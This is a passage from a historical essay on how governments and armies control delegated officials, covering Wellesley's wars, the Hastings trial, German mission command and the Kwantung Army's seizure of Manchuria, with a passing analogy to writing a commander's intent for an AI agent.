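Shore's successor, Lord Wellesley, conquered Mysore in 1799 and much Maratha territory between 1803 and 1805. He could do so largely within the terms of the Act. The governor-general judged for himself whether an enemy was preparing to attack, and London heard his version months later. He could also enlarge the exception by signing defence treaties, because he could lawfully fight the enemies of each new ally. The war of 1803 grew out of such a treaty with the Marathas' nominal leader.

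London could also lift the ban whenever it chose, so the Act restrained the governor-general more than the government that had passed it. In 1798 ministers feared France would join forces with Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, and the secret committee told Wellesley not to wait for an attack if he believed France and Tipu were planning one. When Wellesley's later wars became too expensive, London replaced him and returned some of the land he had taken but kept much of the rest.

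### The trial of Warren Hastings

The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, meaning it prosecuted him before the House of Lords. The politician Edmund Burke led the case with help from Philip Francis, one of the three councillors who had opposed Hastings in Bengal. Opposition within the council had thus helped alert Parliament, though about ten years late. The trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, when the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge. Only 29 peers voted, about fourteen years after the main events.

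Hastings was acquitted, but only after he had spent seven years as a defendant and about £70,000 on lawyers, though the Company later gave him a pension and a loan. A later governor-general could reasonably fear a similar trial even if he expected to be acquitted.

Personal corruption among senior officials seems to have declined after the 1780s, but Hastings's trial was only one possible cause. Lord Cornwallis became governor-general in 1786, before the trial opened, and soon raised the pay of the Company's revenue collectors and stopped their private trade. London also began to choose governors-general from the nobility more often than from the Company's own merchants. Choi, in an undergraduate thesis based on Company correspondence, argues that the directors later pursued dishonest employees even when doing so cost more than they could hope to recover. In 1843 they spent a year investigating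 whether a captain had robbed his own stranded ship and blamed the local people. These cases suggest that the Company had become strict about theft, though not necessarily because of the trial.

Parliament did less to deter crimes that did not enrich anyone. The 1784 Act set up a special court for offences committed in India, but the court seems never to have heard a case. The Act also required Company servants to declare their fortunes on oath when they came home, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1786.

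The Hastings trial gave governors-general little reason to avoid wars. Burke wanted to charge him over the Rohilla War of 1774, in which Hastings hired out Company troops to help an ally conquer a neighbour, but the Commons rejected that charge. The prosecutors pressed charges before the Lords over Hastings's demands on the ruler of Benares, the seizure of treasure from the princesses of Awadh, presents and contracts. In 1808, Wellesley's opponents asked the Commons to condemn him for taking territory from Awadh, but the House refused and passed a motion approving his conduct.

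## Mission command in the Prussian and German armies

Spain and Britain mostly judged their distant officials after they had acted. The Prussian army concentrated on training its officers beforehand to understand what their superiors wanted to achieve, and expected them to act on that understanding when their orders no longer fitted the situation. Germans came to call this approach Auftragstaktik, and English-speaking armies call it mission command. The superior states the purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate.

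### What a mission order contains

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) gives a detailed modern description of mission orders. A mission order sets out the mission, the troops available, the commander's intent, the general concept of the operation, a task for each unit, and only as much coordination as the units need. Each task covers who, what, when, where and, above all, why, but the subordinate decides how to carry it out.

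The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, because they must act within it once the plan stops working. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge until noon so that the enemy cannot reach the town behind it. If the enemy starts wading across upstream, a captain who knows the purpose will move to the ford rather than stay at the bridge as ordered.

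A subordinate given a vague or divided purpose has to guess what his commander wants. In a 1907 example translated by Tactical Notebook, the German writer Clemens Spohn described an officer who was ordered to hold a hill and also protect a flank, but could protect the flank only by leaving the hill.

Superiors can check before an operation whether a subordinate has understood its purpose. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push as far as he could into enemy country. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman answered within a week that he would keep the Confederate army too busy to send troops against other Union forces. Grant's instructions had not spelled this out, so the reply showed that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

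Orders this short depend on common training, which makes the two officers likely to read them the same way, and on a similar picture of the situation. They also depend on trust. The superior has to rely on the subordinate's judgement, and the subordinate has to believe that an honest mistake will not end his career. The historian Marco Sigg warns that Auftragstaktik does not mean "go ahead", since the subordinate must know exactly what the superior wants and under what conditions. In the terms of Alonso and Matouschek's model, the army tries to reduce the delegate's bias before the battle so that it can use his better knowledge at less risk.

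A German officer, Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, separates three kinds of initiative according to how much the subordinate changes:

| What the subordinate changes | What still limits him | When he may do it |
|---|---|---|
| The method | His mission | Always |
| The mission | His superior's intent | The situation has changed fundamentally, and he cannot wait for or obtain a decision |
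| The intent itself | His professional judgement | He cannot consult his superior in time, and sees an extraordinary opportunity or a pointless sacrifice of his unit |

German doctrine covers the first two. Sonnenberger treats the third as a logical extension that nobody has written into the rules. For the second, he offers a test that an officer can apply on the spot by asking whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. An officer who departs from his mission must report it as soon as possible and answer for it.

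### From the cabinet order of 1858 to the manuals

In December 1858 Prince William, who had just become regent of Prussia, issued a cabinet order against superiors interfering too early in their subordinates' work. He wrote that this spoiled officers' enjoyment of the service and kept them from learning independence. It also hurt the superiors, who kept doing their previous jobs instead of preparing for higher ones. Later officers called the order the "Magna Charta of Independence". Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* bases this history largely on the research of Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote the first scholarly study of mission command's origins.

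Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, enthusiastically adopted the new policy. He recorded a story in which a general saw a staff officer calmly carrying out an order and told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

Breech-loading rifles gave the policy a practical purpose. They made it deadly to attack in dense columns, so troops had to spread out, and a commander could no longer direct them all himself. In Prussia's wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, junior officers often acted without waiting for orders and sometimes made up for their generals' mistakes. But some commanders suppressed initiative, while others had to urge it on reluctant subordinates.

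Critics known as the "normal-tacticians", among them the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted the army to make standard formations and procedures binding. They argued that an infantry attack needed many units to concentrate their fire on the same place at the same time, and that officers who each followed their own judgement might scatter it. They also feared that some officers would claim more independence than the purpose of their orders allowed.

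The army's manual of 1888 favored independence, but the dispute continued until the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. According to *Infantry Doctrine*, the war minister formed a commission in January 1906 in which Hans von Plessen led the traditionalists and Karl von Fasbender the reformers. The infantry manual that followed in May made Auftragstaktik part of the whole German military system.

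Two years later the Kaiser went further. His preface to the field service regulations, printed in the British War Office's *Regulations (Felddienst Ordnung, 1908) of the German Army* (1908), forbade superior officers to issue orders restricting the latitude that the regulations gave commanders. The same regulations describe discipline as the backbone of the army. German officers therefore had to be both obedient and independent, and nobody could specify in advance exactly when each was required.

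### Why doing nothing was the worse fault

The German army judged passivity or indecision more harshly than a wrong action. The US Army copied the idea into its 1941 field manual, under which inaction and missed opportunities warranted "more severe censure" than an error of judgement.

The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance, as the officer sees it, that attacking is the right decision. Let the blame for a mistaken attack be 1 and the blame for mistakenly staying put be k. He expects less blame from attacking when

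(1 − p) × 1 < p × k, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If wrongly attacking and wrongly staying put bring equal blame, an officer attacks when he thinks attacking is probably right. If wrongly staying put brings three times the blame, he attacks whenever he thinks the chance of being right exceeds 25 percent, including many cases in which he believes the attack is probably a mistake.

An army might still want this rule. Officers seldom get into trouble for waiting for orders, so without some pressure to act they may wait too often. The rule also leads to the right decisions if a missed opportunity harms the army three times as much as a failed attack. But that ratio depends on rank. A lieutenant's mistaken attack may lose a platoon, while a general's can expose an entire front. A single rule for every rank is therefore most dangerous when senior commanders follow it.

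Boldness also led to casualties among the officers the army had trained to exercise judgement. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that half the officers in its infantry brigades were casualties. Stahel points out that nobody can separate the effect of Auftragstaktik on such losses from the effect of the wider German habit of leading from the front.

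### What Sigg found when he looked for it

Sigg studied how the German army applied mission command between 1869 and 1945. He surveyed the wars of unification, the First World War and the 1940 campaign in the west, then examined the 10th, 385th and Grossdeutschland divisions on the Eastern Front in detail. He found little initiative at the lower levels, where it was reputedly most common. Commanders normally led through planning and a strict hierarchy. In *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a review of Sigg's book, Ångström (2025) describes mission command in that army as an emergency solution for when an opportunity was vanishing or a superior was out of reach.

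In 1944, one German training chief told officers what to expect: "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." His figures were not a count of actual cases. The three divisions in Sigg's study fought mainly on the defensive in 1942 and 1943, when junior officers had fewer opportunities to act on their own than they would have had in an advance, so officers may have shown more initiative in the early campaigns.

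Sigg found that senior commanders, by contrast, insisted on freedom of action even when it contradicted the intent of their orders. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority and a constant overestimate of what an attack could achieve. According to Stahel, generals in the Second World War often pursued their own plans on the pretext that they were following orders "to destroy the enemy". An intent that broad gives a general a respectable reason for nearly any attack, so it no longer limits what he does.

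Sigg suspected a "tank mentality". Stahel, who has written a book on Hitler's panzer generals, disagrees because many of the army's generals came from the infantry and artillery, and he sees an aggressive culture across the whole army. On either explanation, the normal-tacticians had been right to worry about overreach, although it came mostly from generals.

### Spicheren, 6 August 1870

Early in the Franco-Prussian War, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, planned to bring two armies together against the French near the river Saar. Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded one of them, pushed his troops onto roads that Moltke had reserved for the other. This brought General Georg von Kameke's division to Saarbrücken too soon. Kameke asked his corps commander whether he could occupy the heights just across the river, and the commander told him to use his own judgement.

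Kameke used it to attack the much stronger heights beyond, at Spicheren. He thought he was chasing a rearguard, but he had run into a whole French corps. Neighbouring Prussian generals heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders. The French commander's colleagues mostly failed to do the same for him, and he withdrew that evening. The Prussians lost nearly 5,000 men and the French about 4,000.

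Kameke had not broken an explicit order, since his corps commander had left the decision to him, but Steinmetz had broken one by taking the wrong roads. Kameke's attack was a mistake given Moltke's aim, which was to trap the French army with his combined forces. The premature fight pushed part of that army back out of reach. The generals who came to Kameke's rescue have the best case for acting without orders, because a division was in danger and there was no time to ask.

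Moltke accepted the victory. He wrote that "the demands of strategy grow silent in the face of a tactical victory", and so came close to promising that he would approve what any subordinate had done, provided the subordinate won. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) quotes this line alongside his warning against abandoning a settled plan without pressing necessity. Kameke became Prussia's war minister three years later. Steinmetz lost his command in September 1870, after further quarrels and an attack at Gravelotte that brought heavy casualties.

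### Stallupönen, 17 August 1914

In August 1914 one German army under Maximilian von Prittwitz had to defend East Prussia against two Russian armies. Prittwitz wanted to keep his forces together near Gumbinnen and meet the first Russian army there. Hermann von François, one of his corps commanders, had moved about 25 kilometres further east to Stallupönen, close to the border. François thought attack was the best defence and did not want to give up the province his men came from.

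When the Russians crossed the border, François fought them. Prittwitz ordered him to break off and fall back. François reportedly replied that he would do so once he had beaten the Russians. A German column struck the open flank of a Russian division, and François's force took about 3,000 prisoners and suffered some 1,300 casualties. That night he withdrew to Gumbinnen.

François clearly overstepped. The order was clear, it had reached him in time, and the man who gave it knew about the battle. None of the conditions in Sonnenberger's table applied. François had also put the purpose at risk, since Prittwitz could not afford to lose a corps in front of his main position. The result was a small success, but it strengthened François's argument for attacking again at Gumbinnen three days later, where the German centre broke. Prittwitz talked of retreating behind the river Vistula and lost his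 post.

François disobeyed again at Tannenberg later that month. Erich Ludendorff, the new chief of staff, ordered him to turn north, but he kept driving east and helped encircle the second Russian army. The Kaiser gave him command of an army in October, but he lost it in November after resisting a demand to send his best corps to help another commander.

### Guderian, May 1940

On 13 May 1940 General Heinz Guderian's three panzer divisions began crossing the river Meuse at Sedan. Lythgoe uses the battle to show how much German initiative depended on central planning. Guderian's staff had rehearsed the crossing and issued detailed orders for it. That night Friedrich Kirchner, who commanded the division in the centre, kept attacking without orders because he knew that Guderian wanted armoured units to keep going once they had broken through. His troops ended up in a narrow wedge with no tanks,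 and French armour was gathering to attack them. Guderian hurried back to the river to get a tank regiment across, and the regiment reached the key ridge just before the French.

Kirchner acted within Guderian's intent, but Guderian's own conduct towards his superiors was harder to defend. On 15 May his superior, Ewald von Kleist, ordered a halt. Guderian protested by telephone and won another day's advance. On the 17th Kleist flew in to reprimand him for going too far, and Guderian offered his resignation. A more senior general, Wilhelm List, refused it and passed on a compromise under which the corps headquarters had to stay where it was but Guderian could carry out a "reconnaissance in force".

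He took that to cover most of his corps. He later said he ran a telephone wire from his forward post back to headquarters so that the high command's listening service could not pick up his orders by radio. On 20 May his tanks reached the Channel coast and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

Guderian stretched a permission and hid how far he was stretching it, which is harder to excuse than openly departing from orders. Whether he acted against his superiors' purpose depends on which superior is meant. The campaign plan needed a fast advance to the coast, and Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wanted to keep moving. Hitler and the army group commander feared an attack on the long open flank. The danger was real, and on 17 May Charles de Gaulle's tanks struck that flank at Montcornet, but in too little strength to matter. Guderian later wrote that nobody had ever told him what to do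 after crossing the Meuse. His memoirs are self-serving, but if this is true, his superiors had set no limits on the largest decision of the campaign.

A week later, outside Dunkirk, he received another order to halt, and this time he obeyed. His tanks stood still for two days while the British prepared to escape by sea. Historians usually count the halt among the worst German decisions of the campaign, so his obedience may have done his side more harm than his earlier disobedience.

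### Why success makes a breach look like good judgement

The reputations of all three generals rest on their victories. Sonnenberger observes that in many historical examples people could judge a departure from orders only afterwards, by whether it succeeded. Ångström credits Sigg with not judging mission command this way. If the term covers only independent action that succeeds, mission command can never fail, and nobody can find out whether it helps to win battles. Separating the method from its outcome also let Sigg consider the harm it did, such as needless losses or delays to a larger attack.

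Suppose 100 officers depart from their orders (the figures are invented). Fifty have good reasons and succeed 70 percent of the time, and the other fifty have bad reasons and succeed 50 percent of the time. An army that judges by results will praise 60 officers, 25 of whom had bad reasons, and blame 40, 15 of whom had good reasons, so it will misjudge two officers in five. The officers it promotes will also remember their victories as proof of their good judgement.

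A fairer review would establish, before considering the result, what the officer knew, whether he could have asked his superior, and whether his superior would have agreed. By that standard Kameke was careless, François insubordinate and Guderian at best evasive. In December 1941 Guderian pulled troops back near Moscow against Hitler's orders. This time he had no victory to excuse him, and Hitler dismissed him. Japanese officers in Manchuria also relied on success to excuse disobedience, but they went much further and acted against their own government.

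### How radio reopened the argument

Mission command had developed partly because a general could not reach his subordinates during a battle. Radio weakened that reason. Between the wars, some contributors to German military magazines argued that radio had reduced the friction between levels of command, and with it the need for subordinates to act independently. Few of them disputed the value of initiative, but they asked whether the problem it had solved still existed.

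Sigg's division studies partly support them. Superiors had better communications and stayed close to the fighting, which let them lead so tightly that their subordinates had little room or need to act alone. The loop time, from question to answer, was now shorter than most engagements, so an officer could seldom claim that he had been unable to ask.

The effect at the top was less predictable. Modern communications let Hitler forbid retreats at fronts hundreds of kilometres away. In the winter of 1941–42 Günther von Kluge, who commanded the army group outside Moscow, sometimes enforced Hitler's ban rigidly and sometimes let troops withdraw to avoid disaster. Guderian's use of a telephone wire also shows that a delegate can work around equipment meant to restrain him, as the governor of Ceylon did when he did not mention the banknotes in his telegrams.

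Each new generation of equipment has revived the dispute. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, studied the American forces between 1989 and 1993. They found that small units' tools, such as satellite navigation and night-vision equipment, mostly supported independent action. Systems that fed information to higher headquarters lowered trust between levels of command, and better radios led superiors to expect constant availability and quick replies. The researchers used their own judgement to score each event as helping, hindering or neutral, so their results describe a pattern but do not measure its size.

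### American doctrine and the case for going further

The US Army still sets out its version of mission command in ADP 6-0. It requires subordinates to exercise "disciplined initiative", which means following their orders and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation, then acting to achieve the commander's intent and reporting when they can.

They must first consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the act serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they should contact the commander. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they stay within that intent. François could not have defended himself under these rules, because his commander had already heard the facts and decided.

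Commanders remain responsible for everything their subordinates do. They should keep tighter control when many units must act together, as in a river crossing, and loosen it in a pursuit. They should also tolerate honest mistakes in training, so that officers learn to use their freedom before lives depend on it.

Those who want to decentralise further argue that the Army preaches initiative but seldom allows it. Even Lythgoe, who opposes them, agrees that commanders control too much. He cites research in which officers chosen for the Army War College scored below the general population on openness to experience, a trait associated with risk-taking, and those chosen to command brigades scored lower still. Another argument for decentralising is speed, since the vice chief of staff warns in the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) that constant observation and deadlier weapons are leaving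 less time for decisions. An enemy who jams communications would also cut units off from their commanders, even those who wanted to keep control.

Supporters of mission command often point to Ukraine. Observers cited in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* credit mission command for the Ukrainian army's tactical superiority over Russia early in the war. They may be right, but people readily credit the winner's method of command for the victory, and Ångström warns that this reasoning is circular.

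The best evidence against giving subordinates even more independence comes from Israel. In the 1956 war, Lythgoe recounts, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and an intent. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The army then gave divisions and corps more power to coordinate, and in 1967 it won decisively. One division improvised its way along the Sinai coast while another carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. The comparison suggests that the added coordination helped, but Israel had also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, which may explain some of the difference.

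*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) challenges the assumption that the officer on the spot understands best. He may see more, but few officers of any rank can work out what the facts mean, and sensors now show distant headquarters much of what he sees. Hill and Niemi want each decision to go to whoever understands it best and can still make it in time. They also expect autonomous weapons to move meaningful control to higher ranks, because a junior officer could not keep pace with machines that coordinate among themselves. Their principle is sensible but hard to apply, because an army rarely knows before a battle who will understand it best, and the senior officer who decides may well choose himself.

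Lythgoe's most useful objection is that a commander's intent rests on a forecast of the battle, which goes out of date as surely as a detailed plan does. Anyone who writes down an intent for an AI agent would face the same difficulty. Subordinates who started with the same picture of the battle come to see it differently without noticing. He therefore wants commanders to continuously repeat a cycle of coordinating the units, explaining the intent, letting subordinates act and collecting their reports. Junior officers tend to resent the reporting as micromanagement, but a commander cannot send help if he does not know where his subordinates have gone on their own initiative. Kirchner's men held their ground at Sedan because Guderian knew where they were and what was coming towards them.

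## How the Japanese army in Manchuria escaped its government

The prime minister of Japan could not dismiss any officer in Manchuria, now north-eastern China, whereas Hitler could dismiss Guderian with a single order. In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, blew up part of a Japanese-owned railway, blamed Chinese troops and began to conquer a region of 30 million people. Their government's policy was to stay out of Chinese affairs, and it feared economic sanctions and war with the Soviet Union. It had heard rumours of a plot for a month, and its telegrams could reach the officers within hours. Slow messages and vague limits therefore explain little of what went wrong.

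### An army that answered to the emperor

The constitution of 1889 gave command of the army and navy to the emperor. The general staff reported to him and not to the cabinet, which controlled diplomacy and the budget. The army minister sat in the cabinet, but he was a general whom the army in effect chose, and if he resigned and the army offered no successor, the cabinet fell. According to *Strategic Disharmony* (Lucas, 1995), officers defined politics as quarrels between regional or private interests, so they felt free to override the political parties on national defence.

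The founders of this system had wanted to prevent disobedience. In an interview for the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019), the historian Danny Orbach traces the system partly to an expedition against Taiwan in 1874. The government cancelled the expedition at the last moment, but its commander sailed anyway, arguing that he had an edict from the emperor, which ministers could not cancel. Yamagata Aritomo, who built the modern army, blamed improper ties between politicians and officers, and tried to cut them by placing the army directly under the emperor.

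Yamagata copied Prussia's system, in which the monarch settled disputes between generals and ministers. Japan's emperor seldom did so, and his wishes usually reached people through advisers. When the army and the cabinet disagreed, nobody decided between them, and a disobedient officer could claim to understand the emperor's will better than the prime minister did.

The army had also imported the German idea of field initiative. *Pure Spirits* (Orbach, 2018) describes a doctrine of "operational discretion" that let junior officers make tactical decisions even against orders. German officers were at least supposed to ask what their superiors would have wanted. The Japanese doctrine spread in the 1910s and 1920s, when the army was running small, secret operations in China that required quick decisions. Ugaki Kazushige, army minister from 1924 to 1927, wrote that a soldier must decide in an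 instant whether to obey or disobey.

### How officers learned that they could disobey

In *Culture of Disobedience*, Orbach (2015) mainly argues that disobedience built up over decades because governments kept tolerating it, and that every failure to deal with it made it worse. He follows more than ten incidents between 1860 and 1931 and finds a series of decisions that were each reasonable at the time but gradually weakened the government's control over its forces.

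The army's disobedience had its origins in the shishi, samurai who attacked foreigners and officials in the emperor's name in the 1860s and helped overthrow the old regime. The new state honoured them as martyrs. By 1913 it would even honour samurai who had fought against its founders, as long as they had sincerely believed they were following the emperor's will. Officers grew up on these stories and came to think that pure motives excused disobedience.

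Courts were often lenient with disobedient patriots. In 1895 Japan's envoy in Seoul organised the murder of the Korean queen without his government's knowledge. A civilian court acquitted him, and a court martial acquitted the officers who took part.

The killing of Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, had more direct consequences. In June 1928 Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku of the Kwantung Army had Zhang's train blown up. Kōmoto's commander, the general staff and the cabinet did not know about the plot. Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi, himself a general, tried to have Kōmoto court-martialled, but the army refused because a trial would have revealed how common disobedience was. It quietly retired him instead. Tanaka had promised the emperor that he would punish those responsible. When he broke that promise, the emperor rebuked him, and he resigned in July 1929.

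The army's penal code of 1881 prescribed death for a commander who moved troops without authority, unless he could not avoid it. But *Let the Commander Respond* (Orbach and Bohrer, 2023) shows that the army also taught soldiers to obey every order from a superior, legal or not, and held only the superior responsible. After military policemen murdered two anarchists and a small boy in 1923, the court acquitted the men accused of killing the boy on orders, and their captain served less than three years of a ten-year sentence. An officer who defied Tokyo could therefore still expect his own men to obey him.

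Orbach's account has a selection problem, since he studied incidents in which officers disobeyed. He says in the podcast that disobedience in the army became negligible once the regime had settled in the 1880s and 1890s, so the tradition alone cannot explain why it returned. The Depression and a Chinese campaign to recover foreign railways and concessions gave officers new reasons to act. But the link between the 1928 and 1931 plots is strong. Both came from the staff of the same army, and the later plotters responded to the earlier failure. Kōmoto's bomb had not led to war because the high command refused to mobilise, so the next plotters designed operations that would each set off another before anyone could stop them.

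### The warnings

In July 1929, Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji and Colonel Itagaki Seishirō, who had taken over Kōmoto's post, began planning to seize Manchuria. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war with the United States and wanted Manchuria's resources for it. The Kwantung Army had about 10,400 men, while Zhang's son and successor, Zhang Xueliang, had about 250,000, so the plan depended on surprise. Ishiwara wrote in May 1931 that the army could create an occasion for war "with a plot and force the nation to go along".

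The government in Tokyo had good warning. *Inadvertent Expansion* reports that on 4 September the foreign ministry received a telegram about a plot by young officers to attack the Chinese army. On 11 September Emperor Hirohito questioned the army minister, Minami Jirō, about discipline and told him to "be even more cautious". On 15 September the consul in Mukden, Manchuria's main city, telegraphed that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions.

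The army's leaders sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to deliver the warning in person, although they could have wired an explicit prohibition that day and ordered Ishiwara and Itagaki home. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled the plotters, "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first to avoid implicating him." The telegraph helped the plotters more than their superiors, because the tip-off travelled much faster than Tatekawa. The plotters brought the attack forward from 27 September to 18 September, the day he was due. When he arrived, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where Tatekawa drank until he passed out.

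### Five days in September

At 10:20 p.m. on 18 September, a lieutenant set off a charge on the South Manchuria Railway just outside Mukden. According to Lucas, the blast left a 31-inch gap in the rail. About 500 Japanese soldiers, supported by two guns placed there in advance, then attacked a Chinese barracks housing up to 10,000 men. Zhang Xueliang had told his troops not to fight back, and the barracks fell within hours. The Japanese army's commander, Honjō Shigeru, was in Port Arthur, and that night his staff persuaded him to approve a wider attack.

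The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijirō already suspected an army conspiracy, since he asked Minami what the world would think if the incident turned out to be one. But Minami did not send the cabinet's instructions until six that evening. The Kwantung Army had already taken Mukden by one o'clock and Changchun, at the other end of the railway, by three.

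Nearly 20 hours had passed between the explosion and the order, ten of them between the start of the cabinet meeting and the sending of the telegram. News could travel much faster. *The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* (1931), an American telegram reporting that Japanese soldiers were occupying other towns, left Beijing at noon on the 19th and reached Washington about seven hours later.

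A quicker order might have saved Changchun, but the conquest of Manchuria took another four and a half months, leaving plenty of time for orders to arrive. The cabinet could pass its wishes to the army only through Minami, who half sympathized with the officers but felt bound by the emperor's wishes. It also depended on the army for information, because the consulates had few staff and the railway's managers shared the army's views. "Under these circumstances I am quite powerless to restrain the military," Wakatsuki told a court secretary that day.

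Hayashi Senjūrō, who commanded the Japanese army in Korea, had meanwhile received a request for reinforcements and moved a brigade to the border. Crossing it meant leaving Japanese territory, which required the emperor's sanction, and the general staff told him to wait. On 21 September the Kwantung Army occupied Kirin, about 100 kilometres east of the railway. Its agents had stirred up unrest there so that it could claim to be protecting Japanese residents. The occupation stretched its forces and gave Hayashi a reason to help. He sent the brigade across that afternoon on his own authority, the kind of act the penal code punished with death.

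The government knew at once that Hayashi had acted without permission. On 22 September the ministers acknowledged that none of them had approved the crossing, but they accepted that it had happened and agreed to pay for it. The emperor then approved it, reportedly with a warning to be more careful in future.

The cabinet had no authority over Hayashi's orders, but it controlled the money, and it gave up its best means of pressure by agreeing to pay. Refusing would have left a brigade stranded abroad during a popular campaign. It would probably also have led Minami to resign and bring down the cabinet, and a more warlike one might have replaced it. Wakatsuki faced the same dilemma three weeks later, when he said he couldn't stay in office indefinitely but couldn't resign either. Hayashi became army minister in 1934 and prime minister in 1937.

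### How the occupation spread

On 23 September the cabinet ordered the Kwantung Army to stay out of northern Manchuria, where the Soviet Union part-owned a railway. The order held for a while. When the army tried the same trick in Harbin as in Kirin, the cabinet did not give in, and the army did not occupy the city until February 1932.

The ministers argued for restraint mainly because they feared how other countries would react. They feared sanctions because trade amounted to about 35 percent of Japan's economy, and they feared the Soviet Union because its troops had routed the Manchurian army only two years earlier. But no country intervened. The Soviet Union offered a non-aggression pact, and the Western powers were busy with the Depression. *Inadvertent Expansion* argues that resistance in Tokyo weakened as each of the feared reactions did not happen. Japanese losses were also low at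 first. The attack on the Mukden barracks caused 24 Japanese casualties, though 2,530 Japanese soldiers died in the whole conquest.

Opposing the army was becoming dangerous for politicians. In October the authorities uncovered a plot by the Cherry Blossom Society, a secret group of officers, to kill the cabinet and put a general in power. The plot's leaders were confined for ten days in a luxurious inn, with alcohol and geisha. Rumours also spread that the Kwantung Army might break away from Japan. Ishiwara apparently encouraged these rumours with a telegram threatening to "separate ourselves from the empire", and the army's leaders took the threat seriously enough to investigate.

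The high command could still stop the Kwantung Army when it insisted. In late November troops set out for Chinchow, Zhang's last important base in the south. The chief of the general staff, Kanaya Hanzō, had by then obtained authority from the emperor to direct the army's operations himself. He repeatedly ordered the troops, in the emperor's name, to turn back, and they obeyed. They took Chinchow in early January, after the cabinet had changed. This episode suggests that the Kwantung Army was not beyond all control in September, when it had ignored wishes that the cabinet passed on through a half-hearted minister rather than firm orders like Kanaya's.

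Wakatsuki's cabinet fell on 12 December, after a failed attempt to form a coalition. His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, favoured a stronger policy in Manchuria, but in a letter of February 1932 he worried that officers would make a habit of acting together and expecting their superiors to approve afterwards. That month Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats and its majority. On 1 March the Kwantung Army's puppet state, Manchukuo, declared its independence. The army promoted both plotters, and Ishiwara received a medal.

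### Revolt or shared policy

Some evidence suggests that the officers in Manchuria were doing what many people in Tokyo wanted. Lucas writes that the general staff's operations division had approved the Kwantung Army's plans to seize Manchuria if an incident occurred. In June 1931, section chiefs in the army's central offices drafted a policy of preparing public opinion for about a year and then using force there. Participants later named 26 officers who had joined the plot, known of it beforehand or worked without authority to create Manchukuo. The plotters also had help from the accomplice who warned them about Tatekawa.

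The Asian Review of Books objects that Orbach's *Curse on This Country*, by blaming flaws in the political system, comes close to absolving civilian leaders and the emperor, many of whom supported expansion. The Saxo Institute (2026), in a University of Copenhagen history blog, goes further and writes that the government itself hoped the trouble in Manchuria would escalate.

That last claim fits poorly with how ministers behaved, since they opposed the advance in closed meetings as well as in public. Wakatsuki also complained privately that officers ignored his requests whenever it suited them. Some outsiders believed him. *Sino-Japanese Peace Negotiations over the Mukden Incident* cites the Chinese politician Hu Hanmin, who had reason to blame Tokyo but thought the attack was most likely the work of a small group of ambitious officers.

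The case for a shared policy is much stronger within the army. Many staff officers in Tokyo wanted Manchuria and disagreed with Ishiwara mainly about timing, as Russian ministers had with Chernyaev over Tashkent. The plotters still overstepped, because approving a plan for an emergency does not authorise anyone to stage one. But they could reasonably expect the army to protect them from the cabinet. Their revolt against the civilian government succeeded because the only people able to put it down were generals who liked its results.

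### From Manchuria to February 1936

Officers soon used the same methods at home. In May 1932 young naval and army officers shot Inukai dead in his residence. The navy's court praised their patriotism, and no officer received more than 15 years in prison. A naval prosecutor who argued that motives should not excuse murder faced so much public anger that he had to resign.

On 26 February 1936 rebel officers led more than 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading figures, including the finance minister. Most of the soldiers were following orders. The army's leaders hesitated, but the emperor demanded that they crush the revolt, and it collapsed within four days. A closed court martial sentenced the ringleaders to death, and this time they were not pardoned. Orbach argues that earlier leniency had encouraged these men, and that they could claim to be carrying out the emperor's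 will only while he stayed silent.

Hirohito might have stopped the Kwantung Army in the same way in 1931, but that would have been harder because the army was winning a popular war abroad. The rebels of 1936 had murdered his advisers in his own capital and were surrounded by loyal troops.

The executions ended the coups but did not bring the army under civilian control. That May the government restored an old rule that only serving officers could be army or navy minister, which strengthened the army's veto over cabinets. Meanwhile, the court martial upheld the duty of absolute obedience. It acquitted soldiers who sincerely believed their orders were legitimate, and even its internal study afterwards held that enlisted men could not be blamed for carrying out a mutiny.

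By late 1936 Ishiwara was a senior officer on the general staff, and he flew to Manchuria to stop the Kwantung Army from meddling in Inner Mongolia. A younger officer, Mutō Akira, reportedly told him that the army was only doing what Ishiwara himself had done in 1931.

### How Italy took back control at Fiume

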